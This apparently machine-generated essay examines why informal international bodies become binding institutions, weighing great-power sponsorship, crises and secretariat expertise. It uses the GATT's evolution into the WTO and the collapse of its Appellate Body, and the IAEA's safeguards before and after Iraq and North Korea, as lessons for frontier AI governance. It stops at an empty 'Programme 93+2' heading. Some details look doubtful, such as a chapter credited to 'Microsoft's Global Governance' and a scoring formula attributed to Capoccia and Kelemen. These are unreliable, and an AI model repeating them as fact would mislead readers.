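# Why informal international bodies harden into strong institutions: great-power backing, crises and expert staff, from the GATT to frontier AI

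## What it means for an international body to harden, and three explanations for it

International bodies are the organisations, treaties and regular meetings through which governments deal with problems that cross borders. Some can demand a great deal of their members and others almost nothing, but a weak body can become strong. In 1985 governments signed a convention to protect the ozone layer that was legally binding but so general that it committed them to very little. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, a long and exact set of binding rules, and then developed a procedure for dealing with countries that broke them.

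Hardening means a lasting rise in how binding, precise or independently enforced a body's rules are. Scholars of international relations mostly explain it in one of three ways. A dominant state, or a small group of states, may use money, diplomacy, threats or access to its market to strengthen the body (sponsorship). A sudden and widely visible failure or attack may change what governments will accept (a shock). Or the body's secretariat (its permanent staff, as distinct from member states' delegates) may take on tasks the founders never gave it (mandate expansion).

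Most real histories include some great-power backing, some crisis and some work by expert staff, which is why people can argue for decades about which had the most effect. The answer matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It would help anyone who wants a strong international body for frontier AI decide whether to lobby Washington, keep a draft treaty ready for the first disaster, or hire very good staff.

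### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets out the standard way to measure hardening, by obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds a state, so that others can hold the state to it under international law. Precision is how exactly the rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how far governments have authorized third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

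Obligation, precision and delegation can vary separately. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The early competition rules of the European Economic Community were vague, yet courts had the power to interpret them and built a rich body of law from them. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precision can even be a sign of low delegation. When governments negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States asked for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" because it wanted to give the court less discretion.

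Abbott and colleagues use a scale of ranked levels for each measure, and two scales for delegation. To see how the scales work, suppose twelve governments set up a Dam Safety Forum by joint declaration in 2001 and replace the declaration with a treaty in 2013.

| Measure | Forum in 2001 | Forum in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation (6 rungs) | Declaration that expressly denies any legal force: rung 1 | Treaty with an escape clause for emergencies: rung 4 |
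| Precision (5 rungs) | "Members will look after their dams": rung 1, since nobody could tell whether a member complies | Inspection of every dam above 50 metres every five years, by a listed method: rung 5 |
| Delegation, disputes (7 rungs) | Ministers bargain: rung 1 | Binding arbitration: rung 5 |
| Delegation, rules and supervision (8 rungs) | A place to negotiate: rung 1 | Staff monitor members and publish the findings: rung 4 |

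(The old GATT, the trade agreement that came before the World Trade Organization, stood at rung 4 for disputes, with arbitration that did not bind.)

The numbers are only ranks, so adding them up would be meaningless, and Abbott and colleagues concede that nobody can fully operationalise the dimensions. To rank mixed cases, they give obligation the most weight, delegation next and precision the least. The Forum is easy to classify because it rises on every scale, but a body that gains inspectors while its rules stay voluntary is much harder.

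If the Forum had instead grown to sixty members, quintupled its budget and opened a headquarters, all under the 2001 declaration, none of its scores would have changed. Something similar happened inside the United Nations. Specialised agencies' share of its budget rose from 45.1 percent in 1950 to 60.5 percent in 1985, according to Haas (1992), *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on experts in world politics. In 2000, Abbott and colleagues still rated those agencies low on obligation and precision and moderate on delegation.

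Informal bodies, which have members and regular meetings but no treaty and little or no independent staff, can grow in the same way. *Concert Governance* (Hagebölling 2021) describes how the G20, a group of large economies, went from managing one financial crisis to steering global policy in general. The G20 reorganised itself along the way, and Hagebölling calls the result "centralization without independence". Such growth may make hardening easier later, but it isn't hardening, because it gives members no new obligations.

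The measures also leave out strictness and compliance. A non-binding declaration can match a treaty word for word. A vague rule can constrain more than an exact one. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow to 40 if a sign reads "drive slowly", but will not slow for a limit of 55. Because the definition excludes effects, researchers can then ask whether hard rules work better.

One borderline case is a body whose standards are not legally binding but whose members deny market access to outsiders who ignore them. This pressure leaves obligation low, but if the body's judgements authorise the exclusion, the body scores on delegation, because the delegation scale includes a level for bodies that legitimise enforcement by individual states.

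### Sponsorship

The idea that strong international arrangements need the backing of a powerful state grew out of an argument about the 1930s. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump was so deep and long because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued more broadly that free trade needs a leading power to start it and keep it going. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, discusses the general view under its current name, the theory of hegemonic stability. A hegemon is a state far more powerful than the rest.

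Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, pointed out that the theory has two versions. In the benevolent version, the hegemon gains so much from order that it provides it and lets other states benefit without contributing. In the coercive version, the hegemon makes them contribute. Both versions assume that order is a public good, which benefits every state regardless of who provides it, and that the other states cannot organise themselves to provide it.

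A small example shows why the last assumption matters so much. Suppose a body costs 100 a year to run, and three states gain 120, 30 and 30 from it. The big state pays alone. Later it declines, and the gains become 70, 60 and 50. Now no state will pay alone, but any two would come out ahead by sharing the cost in proportion to their gains. The body's survival then depends on whether they can strike a deal, which the theory assumed they could not. In Snidal's own models, a hegemon's decline can even leave the group as a whole better off, with the gains more fairly distributed.

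Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) reached a related conclusion by different reasoning. Governments may keep an existing institution going after the power that built it has declined, because it already gives them information about each other and makes the next bargain easier to reach, and because building a new one is harder than maintaining it.

Later writers shifted attention from a single hegemon to whichever governments are able to move first. Gruber, in *Ruling the World*, calls this ability "go-it-alone power" and uses it to explain European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Suppose the old arrangement is worth 10 to a reluctant government. Its neighbours form a club without it, business moves inside the club, and the government's position drops to 4. Joining would raise it to 6, so the government joins voluntarily but ends up worse off than it began, because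 the old arrangement is no longer available.

Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) applies a similar logic to regulation, with market size as the measure of power. When the United States and the European Union agree on a standard, smaller economies mostly have to follow it to keep their customers. If they disagree, the result is rival standards or an agreement that governments don't carry out.

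Sponsors do not always want a hard body, though. Gruber (2003), in *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations*, argues that the winners often leave the terms loose on purpose, so that the losers can soften them later and have less reason to revolt. If so, a powerful sponsor could explain both why a body exists and why it stays weak. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, welcomes Gruber's explanation of why states join but rejects his explanation of why institutions have multiplied and grown stronger.

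Sponsors can also turn against the institutions they created. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues, 2024) observes that American presidents from George W. Bush to Joe Biden, or senior members of their administrations, have at times attacked institutions central to the order the United States had led.

### Shocks

Political scientists use the term "critical junctures" when they study the effects of crises. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines these as fairly short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Existing rules, interests and habits normally keep an institution from changing much. During a juncture these constraints weaken, and leaders have more options. Afterward the constraints return and protect whatever the leaders chose. The choice becomes harder to undo each year, so an event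 of a few weeks can shape an institution for fifty years.

A critical juncture need not end in change. Leaders can seriously consider a reform, come close to adopting it and then restore the old arrangement. Capoccia and Kelemen insist on counting these near misses, because a researcher who studies only the crises that led to reform will overestimate how often crises do so. They also insist on naming the institution for which a juncture is critical, since a banking crash may open the rules on bank capital to change without affecting the rules on fisheries.

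Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on change, from productive conditions, which determine the outcome while those constraints are loose. Most shocks seem to be permissive conditions, since a disaster can make ministers willing to sign an agreement but can't provide its content.

A crisis can sometimes narrow the options for reform, if the failure is specific enough. Reformers have an obvious gap to close when inspectors have missed a hidden site, but not after a market panic with ten plausible causes.

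### Secretariats and experts

Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in tracing the independence of these organisations' staff to two sources. Officials apply impersonal rules, which people in modern societies tend to accept as legitimate, and they know things that the member governments don't. Much twentieth-century theory held that states simply control international organisations, but Barnett and Finnemore could find no detailed study of an organisation that supports this.

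That authority lets officials sort the world into categories and settle what words mean. The UN refugee agency's working definition of "refugee" affects which of thousands of people receive protection. Officials of several organisations have argued that "security" should cover human rights and the environment as well as invasion, which gives their organisations grounds to get involved in a country's internal affairs. The classing of abuses in apartheid South Africa as a threat to security is a weaker example of officials' influence, because the decision was made by the UN Security Council, which consists of governments.

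Staff can raise precision and delegation in this way without a new treaty. Obligation is harder to raise because states normally have to consent to it, but there are indirect ways to raise it. For example, Abbott and colleagues mention that the World Bank's policies on environmental assessment and indigenous peoples become legally binding once the Bank writes them into a loan agreement.

Principal-agent theory, from economics, treats the same facts as a problem of control. States are the principals and the organisation is their agent, much as a lawyer is a client's agent. The agent knows more than the principals and may have different goals, so they monitor it, limit its discretion and withhold money.

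Barnett and Finnemore object that principal-agent theory needs to know in advance what the agent wants, which is hard to establish for an international secretariat. A lawyer has a career before taking on a client, whereas a secretariat gets its mission from the states that the theory expects it to defy. Many officials at NATO and at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organisations, contrary to the usual guess that bureaucrats want larger budgets and more turf. A secretariat's desire to expand its mandate therefore has to be shown case by case, since it may have grown against its officials' wishes.

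Much of the relevant expertise is found outside secretariats. Haas studies what he calls epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy project. Governments facing a problem they do not understand ask these experts for advice, and use it to define both the problem and their own interests. The network's influence lasts when its members take up posts in ministries and secretariats. Cooperation can then continue even when the distribution of power no longer compels it.

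Drawing on G. John Ikenberry's study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War and on some earlier research, Haas concludes that how far states follow experts' preferences depends strongly on the distribution of power. In that settlement, economists could agree only on matters outside the political fight. The evidence is also thin in places. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most of the later research studied groups of scientists, one case at a time.

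The explanations based on crises and on expert staff overlap. Haas notes that it often takes a crisis to push leaders out of their routines and towards experts, and that a scientific finding can itself be the shock once it reaches the news. Experts may therefore sometimes cause the crisis that makes leaders listen to them.

### What each explanation predicts

If the mechanisms work as described, they should leave different traces.

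| Driver | Timing | Who drafts the text | If the driver goes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Follows a change in the sponsor's interests, law or power, with or without a crisis | The sponsor's own ministries and regulators, often from domestic rules | Enforcement weakens, unless members have come to value the body for its own sake |
| Shock | A jump within months or a few years of the event | Whoever has a proposal ready | Before adoption, reform stalls; after adoption, the new rules stay |
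| Secretariat | Gradual, including in quiet years | Staff and the experts close to them | Existing rules stay, but their scope stops growing |

The last column separates the explanations best, and theorists of power disagree with one another about it. Krasner's argument implies that a body decays when its sponsor leaves, while *After Hegemony* implies that it can carry on. One body that has lost its sponsor is therefore better evidence than several that still have one.

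### Four tests, and the difference between a cause and a date

Four questions apply to each driver in each case:

1. Did the driver come before the hardening?
2. Did it shape the content of the new rules?
3. Did hardening ever occur without it? If so, it is not necessary.
4. Did it ever occur without hardening? If so, it is not sufficient.

The imaginary Dam Safety Forum might have hardened as follows. A dam failed in 2004, and nothing followed. In 2006 the secretariat circulated a draft inspection treaty, which ministers shelved. In 2010 the largest member, which had a strict dam law, stopped lending to countries without inspections. In 2011 a second dam failed and killed thousands. In 2013 ministers signed the treaty, which combined the 2006 draft with the 50-metre threshold from the largest member's law.

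The secretariat and the sponsor both pass the test of content. The 2011 disaster, which a newspaper would credit, came first but left no trace in the text. The failure of 2004 also shows that a disaster alone was not enough. The draft alone was not enough either, since it went unused for years.

Whether the 2011 disaster caused the treaty or only affected when it was signed depends on what would have happened without the disaster. If the lending ban would have persuaded the ministers to sign by 2016 anyway, the disaster only brought the signing forward by three years. If they would otherwise have abandoned the draft, the disaster was a cause of the treaty, even though none of the text came from it. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* defines an event as critical only if it might not have happened and was causally important to the result.

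Capoccia and Kelemen score a juncture's effect on an outcome as (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁), where P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture and P₁ is the probability after it. The score is higher when the rise is large and the final probability is close to 1. A decision taken years ahead that lifts the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.33, while one taken hours before the outcome that lifts it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05. They do not expect historians to calculate such scores, because nobody knows the probabilities, but the formula guards against crediting whatever happened last.

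The recommended rule for judging what would have happened otherwise is to change history as little as possible. The best alternatives to consider are those that the people involved discussed and narrowly rejected. Minutes and rejected drafts often record these as fully as the options they chose.

Comparing bodies helps with the third and fourth tests, because what is hypothetical in one case may have happened in another. But people facing a later crisis know how earlier ones turned out and adjust to them, and none of the tests can correct for this. A handful of international bodies whose designers watched one another are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of unconnected cases.

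## Trade from 1947: the GATT, the WTO and the loss of its appeals body

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 as a stopgap. Governments wanted to start cutting tariffs while they negotiated a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO), which would have had voting rules, a secretariat and detailed procedures for disputes. Palmeter and Mavroidis's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization* lists eight governments that first applied the agreement, including the United States, Britain and France. They applied it provisionally and promised to follow its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. Patterson and Patterson's *The Road from GATT to MTO* (1994) notes that this spared them formal ratification and let the United States keep barring foreign ships from its coastal trade.

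The ITO never came into being. Negotiators finished its charter at Havana in 1948, but it met strong opposition within the United States, and by the end of 1950 the Truman administration had given up on getting it through Congress, as Toye recounts in *The International Trade Organization*. This left the GATT to run a code of trade rules with almost no organisation behind it. Its officials came from the interim commission that was supposed to prepare the ITO. Its text had two very general clauses on disputes and, as Rubini (2021) points out, no mention of who should decide them.

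The United States backed the GATT's rules much more strongly than it backed an organisation. The 1947 text drew heavily on State Department drafts, according to the Cato Institute's *Uruguay Round*, and in the early years the American economy made up about 65 percent of the members' combined output. But the United States opposed the modest Organization for Trade Cooperation that some governments proposed in 1955, and in 1975 it refused to allow the word "management" in the title of a new consultative group.

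The GATT grew anyway, mostly through habit. In the 1950s members began sending disputes to panels of delegates from neutral countries, who gave vaguely worded rulings. *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure* (Hudec 1999) explains that the vagueness did little harm because many of the delegates had negotiated the agreement together and knew what they had meant. The panels fell out of use in the 1960s because the new European Community wanted legal leeway for its special trade arrangements, and rich members did not want to litigate the many grievances developing countries were bringing. The United States pushed for a revival in the 1970s, and in 1979 governments wrote down the customary procedure.

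### How the loser's veto worked, and how it ended

Under the old procedure, a government with a complaint first asked the other side for talks. If the talks failed, it asked the members to set up a panel, which heard both sides and wrote a report. The report became legally binding only when the members adopted it. If the loser then did nothing, the winner could ask the members for permission to retaliate by withdrawing some of its own trade concessions.

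The 1947 text provided for majority votes, but in practice members decided by consensus, so any member could block a decision by objecting. A defendant could therefore block the panel, its report and any retaliation.

GATT members authorised retaliation only once, in a case that *Not So Member-driven After All* (Vidigal 2025) describes. The United States had failed to lift illegal limits on dairy imports, so in 1952 the Netherlands asked to limit its 1953 imports of American wheat flour to 57,000 tons. A working party allowed 60,000. The United States abstained instead of objecting, and the Dutch never used the permission. In 1988 Canada and the European Communities sought similar permission after the United States ignored a ruling on its petroleum taxes. The American delegate blocked even a proposal for a small group to examine Canada's request.

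The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed the rule when it opened on 1 January 1995. Each step now goes ahead unless every member objects, including the government that wants it. The WTO also added a seven-member Appellate Body, with three members hearing each appeal.

| Step | GATT | WTO from 1995 | WTO after December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | Defendant could object (much harder from 1989) | Automatic | Automatic |
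| Appeal | None | Three members of the Appellate Body | None, except among governments that agree on a substitute |
| Making the ruling binding | Loser could object | Automatic, after any appeal | Loser can appeal to an empty bench and stall the ruling |
| Retaliation | Target could object | Automatic on request, if the loser does not comply | Out of reach while the ruling is stalled |

This was hardening on all three measures. Obligation rose because a permanent treaty replaced a provisional one. Precision rose because the package ran to more than thirty agreements, covering services and intellectual property as well as goods. *The Transformation of World Trade* (Pauwelyn 2005) counts only two that do not bind every member. Delegation rose most. Governments responded by suing each other more. Hudec counted 98 cases in the first 3.3 years, or about 30 a year, compared with 16 a year in 1990–93,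 although some of the increase came from there being more rules to break.

### Did the weak procedure need replacing?

The GATT's old dispute procedure worked better than its design would suggest. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) traced 207 complaints filed from 1948 through 1989. Panels or the full membership ruled on 88 of them and found for the complainant in 68. The outcome is known for 67 of those 68, and in 60 (90 percent) the defendant removed the offending measure or corrected at least part of it.

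That figure leaves out governments that gave up before getting a ruling. Hudec and his co-authors therefore also reviewed the withdrawn complaints, and judged that nine were legally sound but failed because the complainant saw no point in continuing. Adding these nine, and the complaints that defendants settled or conceded, gives 139 valid complaints with known results, 88 percent of which ended well for the complainant.

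| Period | Complaints filed | Valid, with known result | Full or partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–59 | 53 | 38 | 97% |
| 1960–69 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| 1970–79 | 32 | 19 | 95% |
| 1980–89 | 115 | 75 | 81% |

(Other counts use different definitions and periods. The WTO's *GATT Disputes* lists 316 disputes from 1948 to 1995.)

The fall in the 1980s looks worse than it was, partly because the mix of cases had changed. In the early years officials favoured cases they could win, which made the record look better, while governments in the 1980s were confident enough in the system to challenge measures with powerful domestic support. But Hudec and colleagues also blame a change in behaviour, as some large members used trade restrictions to force concessions from others. The United States was the defendant in nine of the 16 failures.

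Even so, the system mostly worked, satisfying four valid complaints out of five. Hudec concludes that compliance depended much more on whether governments wanted a working legal order than on whether the procedure was compulsory. In December 1988, during the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations (1986–94), governments agreed to make the creation of panels nearly automatic but kept the losing government's veto over rulings. Most of them thought it unproductive to force rulings on governments that were not ready to accept them, but they changed their minds within a year.

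### Section 301 and the bargain over the veto

The reason was Section 301 of the American Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president punish foreign trade practices that the United States judges unfair, without waiting for anyone else's ruling. Congress greatly expanded it in 1988, adding a "Super 301" and several versions for particular grievances. The other GATT members called a special meeting to demand a change of policy. American officials answered that they had to act alone because GATT procedure was slow and any defendant could veto the result.

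The other governments then offered to give up the veto if the United States gave up unilateral sanctions. The United States accepted, with some reservations about keeping the domestic part of the Section 301 process. The WTO's dispute rules therefore contain an automatic procedure, which addressed the American complaint, and a ban on governments punishing violations on their own authority, because the other governments had objected to that practice.

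Congress passed the law in August 1988, but four months later ministers still decided to keep the veto, so the law alone evidently didn't move them. In May 1989 the United States named Japan, Brazil and India as targets under Super 301. That seems more likely to have changed the ministers' minds, since three large members now faced a practical prospect of sanctions.

The United States sponsored the stronger procedure through threats, which differs from the usual account of a leading power building a court because it favours courts. Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, adds that American officials also wanted automatic rulings because they believed the United States broke the rules less often than others. But the 1988 episode over petroleum taxes suggests they were content with the veto when they were losing. Most of the other members wanted a stronger procedure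 to restrain the United States.

### A European plan and an American ultimatum

The push for a new organisation was separate from the effort to end the veto, which did not require one. In a study for a British institute, the trade lawyer John Jackson proposed a World Trade Organization with few rules of its own, to serve as an umbrella over the GATT and its many side agreements. The European Community drew heavily on that study for its own plan in the spring of 1990, and Canada made a similar proposal at about the same time. Miriam Camps and William Diebold had argued for reorganising the GATT as early as 1983, in a study for an American think tank, but no government had taken up their idea as a negotiating proposal.

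American officials were "cool and non-committal" when the idea came up in private meetings that February, according to Raghavan's *An International Trade Organisation to Protect TNCs?* (1990). They had reason to worry about Congress, which had killed the ITO to protect its own powers over trade. In October 1990 the United States instead proposed a GATT Management Board, which might later draw up plans for a successor. It dropped its opposition to the organisation only in the last days of the talks, in December 1993, nearly four years after first hearing the idea. Even then, it asked for the name to be changed from "Multilateral" to "World" Trade Organization.

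The United States and the European Community worked together to get other countries to join. The GATT's most-favoured-nation rule made this difficult, because a member that lowered a tariff for one country had to lower it for all members. A developing country that disliked the new agreement on patents, for example, could have refused to sign and stayed in the old GATT, and its exporters would still have faced low tariffs in America and Europe.

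In 1991 American and European negotiators agreed on a plan they privately called "the power play". They would withdraw from the GATT of 1947 and sign a GATT of 1994 that was identical in substance but legally separate. Their old promises of market access would lapse, and the new ones would cover only countries that accepted the entire package. Any country that refused would lose guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. The plan is a clear example of Gruber's "go-it-alone power".

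Steinberg (2002) finds in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* that trade rounds have opened with bargaining in which every member has a formally equal say, and closed with the strongest members using their power to settle the outcome. He calls consensus decision-making at the GATT and WTO "organized hypocrisy". The power play explains well why so many countries accepted the whole package, but not why the package contained an appeals court, because the negotiators had agreed on the main elements of the new dispute procedure before 1991.

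### Secretariat officials who distrusted law

The GATT's first two heads were the staff best placed to push it towards binding law, and both opposed doing so, which suggests that ambitious staff did not drive the change. Eric Wyndham White thought the job was to broker tariff cuts and that strict attention to legal rules got in the way. His successor, Olivier Long, was more interested in how to manage the institution, but he too doubted that legalism helped trade, and he spoke approvingly of "evolution through tolerance", meaning tolerance of measures that broke the rules.

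Around 1980, after panels of diplomats had produced several embarrassingly poor decisions, the GATT secretariat saw that it would have to rely on legal argument. Membership had passed eighty, the close-knit group of earlier years had gone, and politicians in national capitals were now reading the rulings. Over several years, the secretariat persuaded governments to let it hire lawyers. The lawyers helped produce a series of well-reasoned rulings in the 1980s, which encouraged governments to bring harder cases. This mandate expansion made GATT law more precise, but governments could still veto rulings.

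Vidigal goes further, arguing that the secretariat largely created the WTO's system of remedies, in which the loser first gets time to comply and the winner may retaliate only if the loser doesn't. His own evidence points to a smaller role for the staff. A panel set out the two-stage procedure in 1962, in a complaint by Uruguay against a group of richer countries. In 1965 a secretariat note described this as the normal procedure, and governments adopted it in 1979. The staff did important work by turning one panel's choice into a standing rule, but they were working from decisions that panels and governments had already made.

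Arthur Dunkel, the director-general from 1980, had a more visible role. In early 1990 he was raising the idea of a new organisation with delegates over dinner. Months earlier, India had objected to his plans for closer cooperation with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and had reminded the secretariat that its role was that of a "functionary". When ministers met in Brussels in December 1990, the annex for an organisational agreement was a blank page, and the talks broke down over farm trade. On 20 December 1991 Dunkel put forward a 436-page draft of the entire Uruguay Round result, which provided for a Multilateral Trade Organization.

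Governments had negotiated much of that text themselves, and the plan for the organisation came from Jackson through the European Community. Dunkel supplied a complete draft agreement when the members could not produce one. The draft was useful to the sponsors but could not replace their support, and it waited two years until the United States and Europe had settled their disputes over agriculture.

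### Was there a shock?

No crash or war explains why the GATT became the WTO in 1995 instead of 1985 or 2005. The best candidate for a triggering crisis is the failed Brussels meeting of December 1990, but its immediate effect was to push aside the question of a new organisation. The failure may have helped indirectly, since a deal that month would probably have come before plans for the organisation could be fully worked out.

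The expansion of Section 301 was a deliberate policy of the most powerful member. It could also be called a shock, because it was sudden and changed what governments would accept, but that would count the same event under two drivers.

The 2008 financial crisis did nothing to harden trade rules, though it was as visible as any economic shock since the 1930s. Steinberg writes that hopes for a broad deal in the Doha Round, the talks that followed the Uruguay Round, had faded before the crisis began, and the crisis did not revive them.

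### What happened when the sponsor changed its mind

The United States grew unhappy with the Appellate Body because its members filled gaps in the agreements and gave exact meanings to phrases that negotiators had left vague on purpose. American officials had expected the body to enforce the agreements, and Steinberg argues that few negotiators foresaw it making law. Legislators can normally correct a court by rewriting the rules, but the WTO's member countries were too divided to do so. The United States proposed letting the two sides in a dispute strike out passages of a ruling that they disliked, but developing countries blocked the idea.

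Vidigal stresses that much of the American grievance concerned the Appellate Body's view of itself as a kind of world trade court. Defeats alone do not explain the American position. Kucik calculates in *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva* that the United States lost 89 percent of the disputes brought against it, close to the 92 percent average for all members. It had simply faced more complaints (154) than the European Union and China combined.

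The founders had abolished the veto over rulings but still required consensus to appoint the people who hear appeals. The United States used this rule in 2016, under President Obama, to refuse one Appellate Body member a second term, and the Trump administration then blocked all appointments. Powell (2018) described Canada gathering thirteen governments in Ottawa to look for a solution, about a year before the body would have too few members to hear appeals. They did not find one, and on 10 December 2019 two of the last three members' terms expired, leaving one member when an appeal requires three. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

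Losing governments soon regained something like their old veto. A ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and an appeal stays pending indefinitely when the appeals body has no members. The United States filed such appeals against rulings on its steel tariffs, and Indonesia filed one against a ruling on its ban on exporting nickel ore. The sponsor's decision therefore also freed other members from an obligation they disliked.

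TWN, a network that campaigns for developing countries, listed several ways around the problem that were already under discussion: treat the American block as a breach of duty, sign a separate protocol without the United States, or use arbitration. In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil, Australia and others chose arbitration and set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members promise to take appeals against each other to a shared pool of arbitrators. Its arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, but the United States and India stayed out, and nobody can compel a non-member to use the arrangement.

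The other half of the 1989 bargain has also broken down. The United States imposed Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, and *Aggressive Unilateralism* (Kerr 2020) argues that American policy has turned more generally from reciprocal trade deals to unilateral action. In 2025 the Trump administration paused its payments to the WTO, which normally cover about 11 percent of the budget. In January 2026 it ordered withdrawals from dozens of international organisations, including the main climate bodies, but not from the WTO.

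Much of the WTO still functions without its appeals body. The agreements still bind, the secretariat still serves the committees, and panels still hear complaints. Delegation has fallen sharply for disputes involving the United States and other members outside the appeals arrangement, but obligation and precision have not formally changed. This partly supports Keohane's argument in *After Hegemony* that members may keep an institution going because it is useful to them. The appeals arrangement also resembles Snidal's case of middling states that provide together what a declining hegemon no longer provides.

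The loss of the appeals body is an imperfect test of what happens when a sponsor leaves, because the United States stayed in the WTO and withheld its consent to new judges. Had it left in 2017, the remaining members could have filled the vacancies themselves, so it did more damage by staying than it might have done by leaving. Any member can block appointments in this way when a body appoints its judges by consensus.

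Great-power backing explains both the GATT's hardening into the WTO in 1995 and the partial reversal when the WTO lost its appeals body better than crises or expert staff do. The secretariat and outside experts supplied much of the agreement's text, and the 1995 date can be explained without a crisis.

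## Nuclear inspections from 1957: the IAEA before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a common model in proposals for an international AI body, began as a plan for sharing uranium. In December 1953 President Eisenhower suggested to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give material to a new agency to pass on to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity. He hoped to shrink the stocks available for weapons and give other governments less reason to build their own bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union held secret talks, a small group of states negotiated a statute in Washington, and the agency opened in Vienna in 1957. Trevor Findlay, in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), calls the agency an American project in many respects, which successive administrations started, developed and funded generously.

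The sharing scheme never got going, partly because the United States began supplying other countries directly, under its own inspection agreements. The IAEA grew instead around another task in its statute, which was to ensure, as far as it could, that nobody used its help for military purposes. It does this through checks it calls safeguards.

### From single reactors to whole countries

The IAEA's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, approved the first safeguards arrangements in 1959, according to the IAEA's legal history (2013). In 1961 it adopted general rules for small reactors, and by 1968 it had extended them to large reactors and to plants that process nuclear fuel. According to the IAEA text, these rules bind a state only once an agreement with that state is in force, and only as far as the agreement incorporates them. A typical agreement covered one reactor or one shipment,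 mainly to reassure the exporter. A country could therefore admit inspectors to an imported reactor and build a second one that nobody inspected.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, required all its members except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting. In August 1967 they submitted identical texts at the Geneva disarmament talks, but left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

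An IAEA committee then wrote a model for the comprehensive safeguards agreement that each state would sign. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany and Japan, worried about their commercial secrets and about costs that competitors in the nuclear-armed states would not bear. The model therefore required the IAEA to ask for only the "minimum amount of information" it needed, and limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants.

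The move to comprehensive agreements strengthened states' obligations more than any later reform, because duties that had applied only to particular imports now covered a whole country. It happened because the two strongest states wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, not because of a sudden failure, and those two states exempted themselves from the compulsory inspections.

### What the inspectors could not see

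Inspectors under the comprehensive agreements worked much like auditors. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should then hold 520. The inspectors weigh the stock, test samples, check their seals and cameras, and find 519. The missing kilogram comes from a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

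They then work out whether measurement error could account for the difference. If it can't, someone may have diverted material.

If the same government mined its own uranium and enriched it in a secret building across the road, none of that uranium would pass through the declared plant, so the sum would still come out right. The inspectors could check that a declaration was correct, but had little means of checking that it was complete.

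The agency knew about this weakness. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) explains that the drafters of the model agreement had considered whether a state's declaration was complete, and that the agreements covered all the material a state should declare as well as what it did declare. The report attributes the gap to practical limits rather than legal ones. The agreements allowed the IAEA to request a "special inspection" at a place outside the usual list, but it had never used this power to look for a hidden site.

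### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad without finding anything missing. In April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up any work on nuclear weapons and gave the IAEA the right to search the whole country. The inspectors, working partly from American intelligence, uncovered a large programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings not on their list.

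This discovery required a military defeat and search powers that few governments would accept voluntarily, because ordinary safeguards had not been enough. The shock therefore depended a good deal on American power.

The second shock came from North Korea, which admitted inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. The United States supplied satellite photographs of two sites where it suspected hidden nuclear waste. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the Swedish lawyer who headed the IAEA, showed such photographs to the Board, which backed his demand for a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council (US Department of Energy timeline, 2021).

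The IAEA had the legal right to request a special inspection, but a request amounted to an accusation, and the accused government could still refuse. Requests would raise less suspicion if inspectors had routine access to more places. South Africa, which had built and dismantled a few bombs before joining the NPT in 1991, showed how well broader access could work when it opened its sites and records to inspectors.

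Exporting governments responded to the same discoveries through their own clubs, chiefly by tightening controls on equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses.

### Programme 93+2

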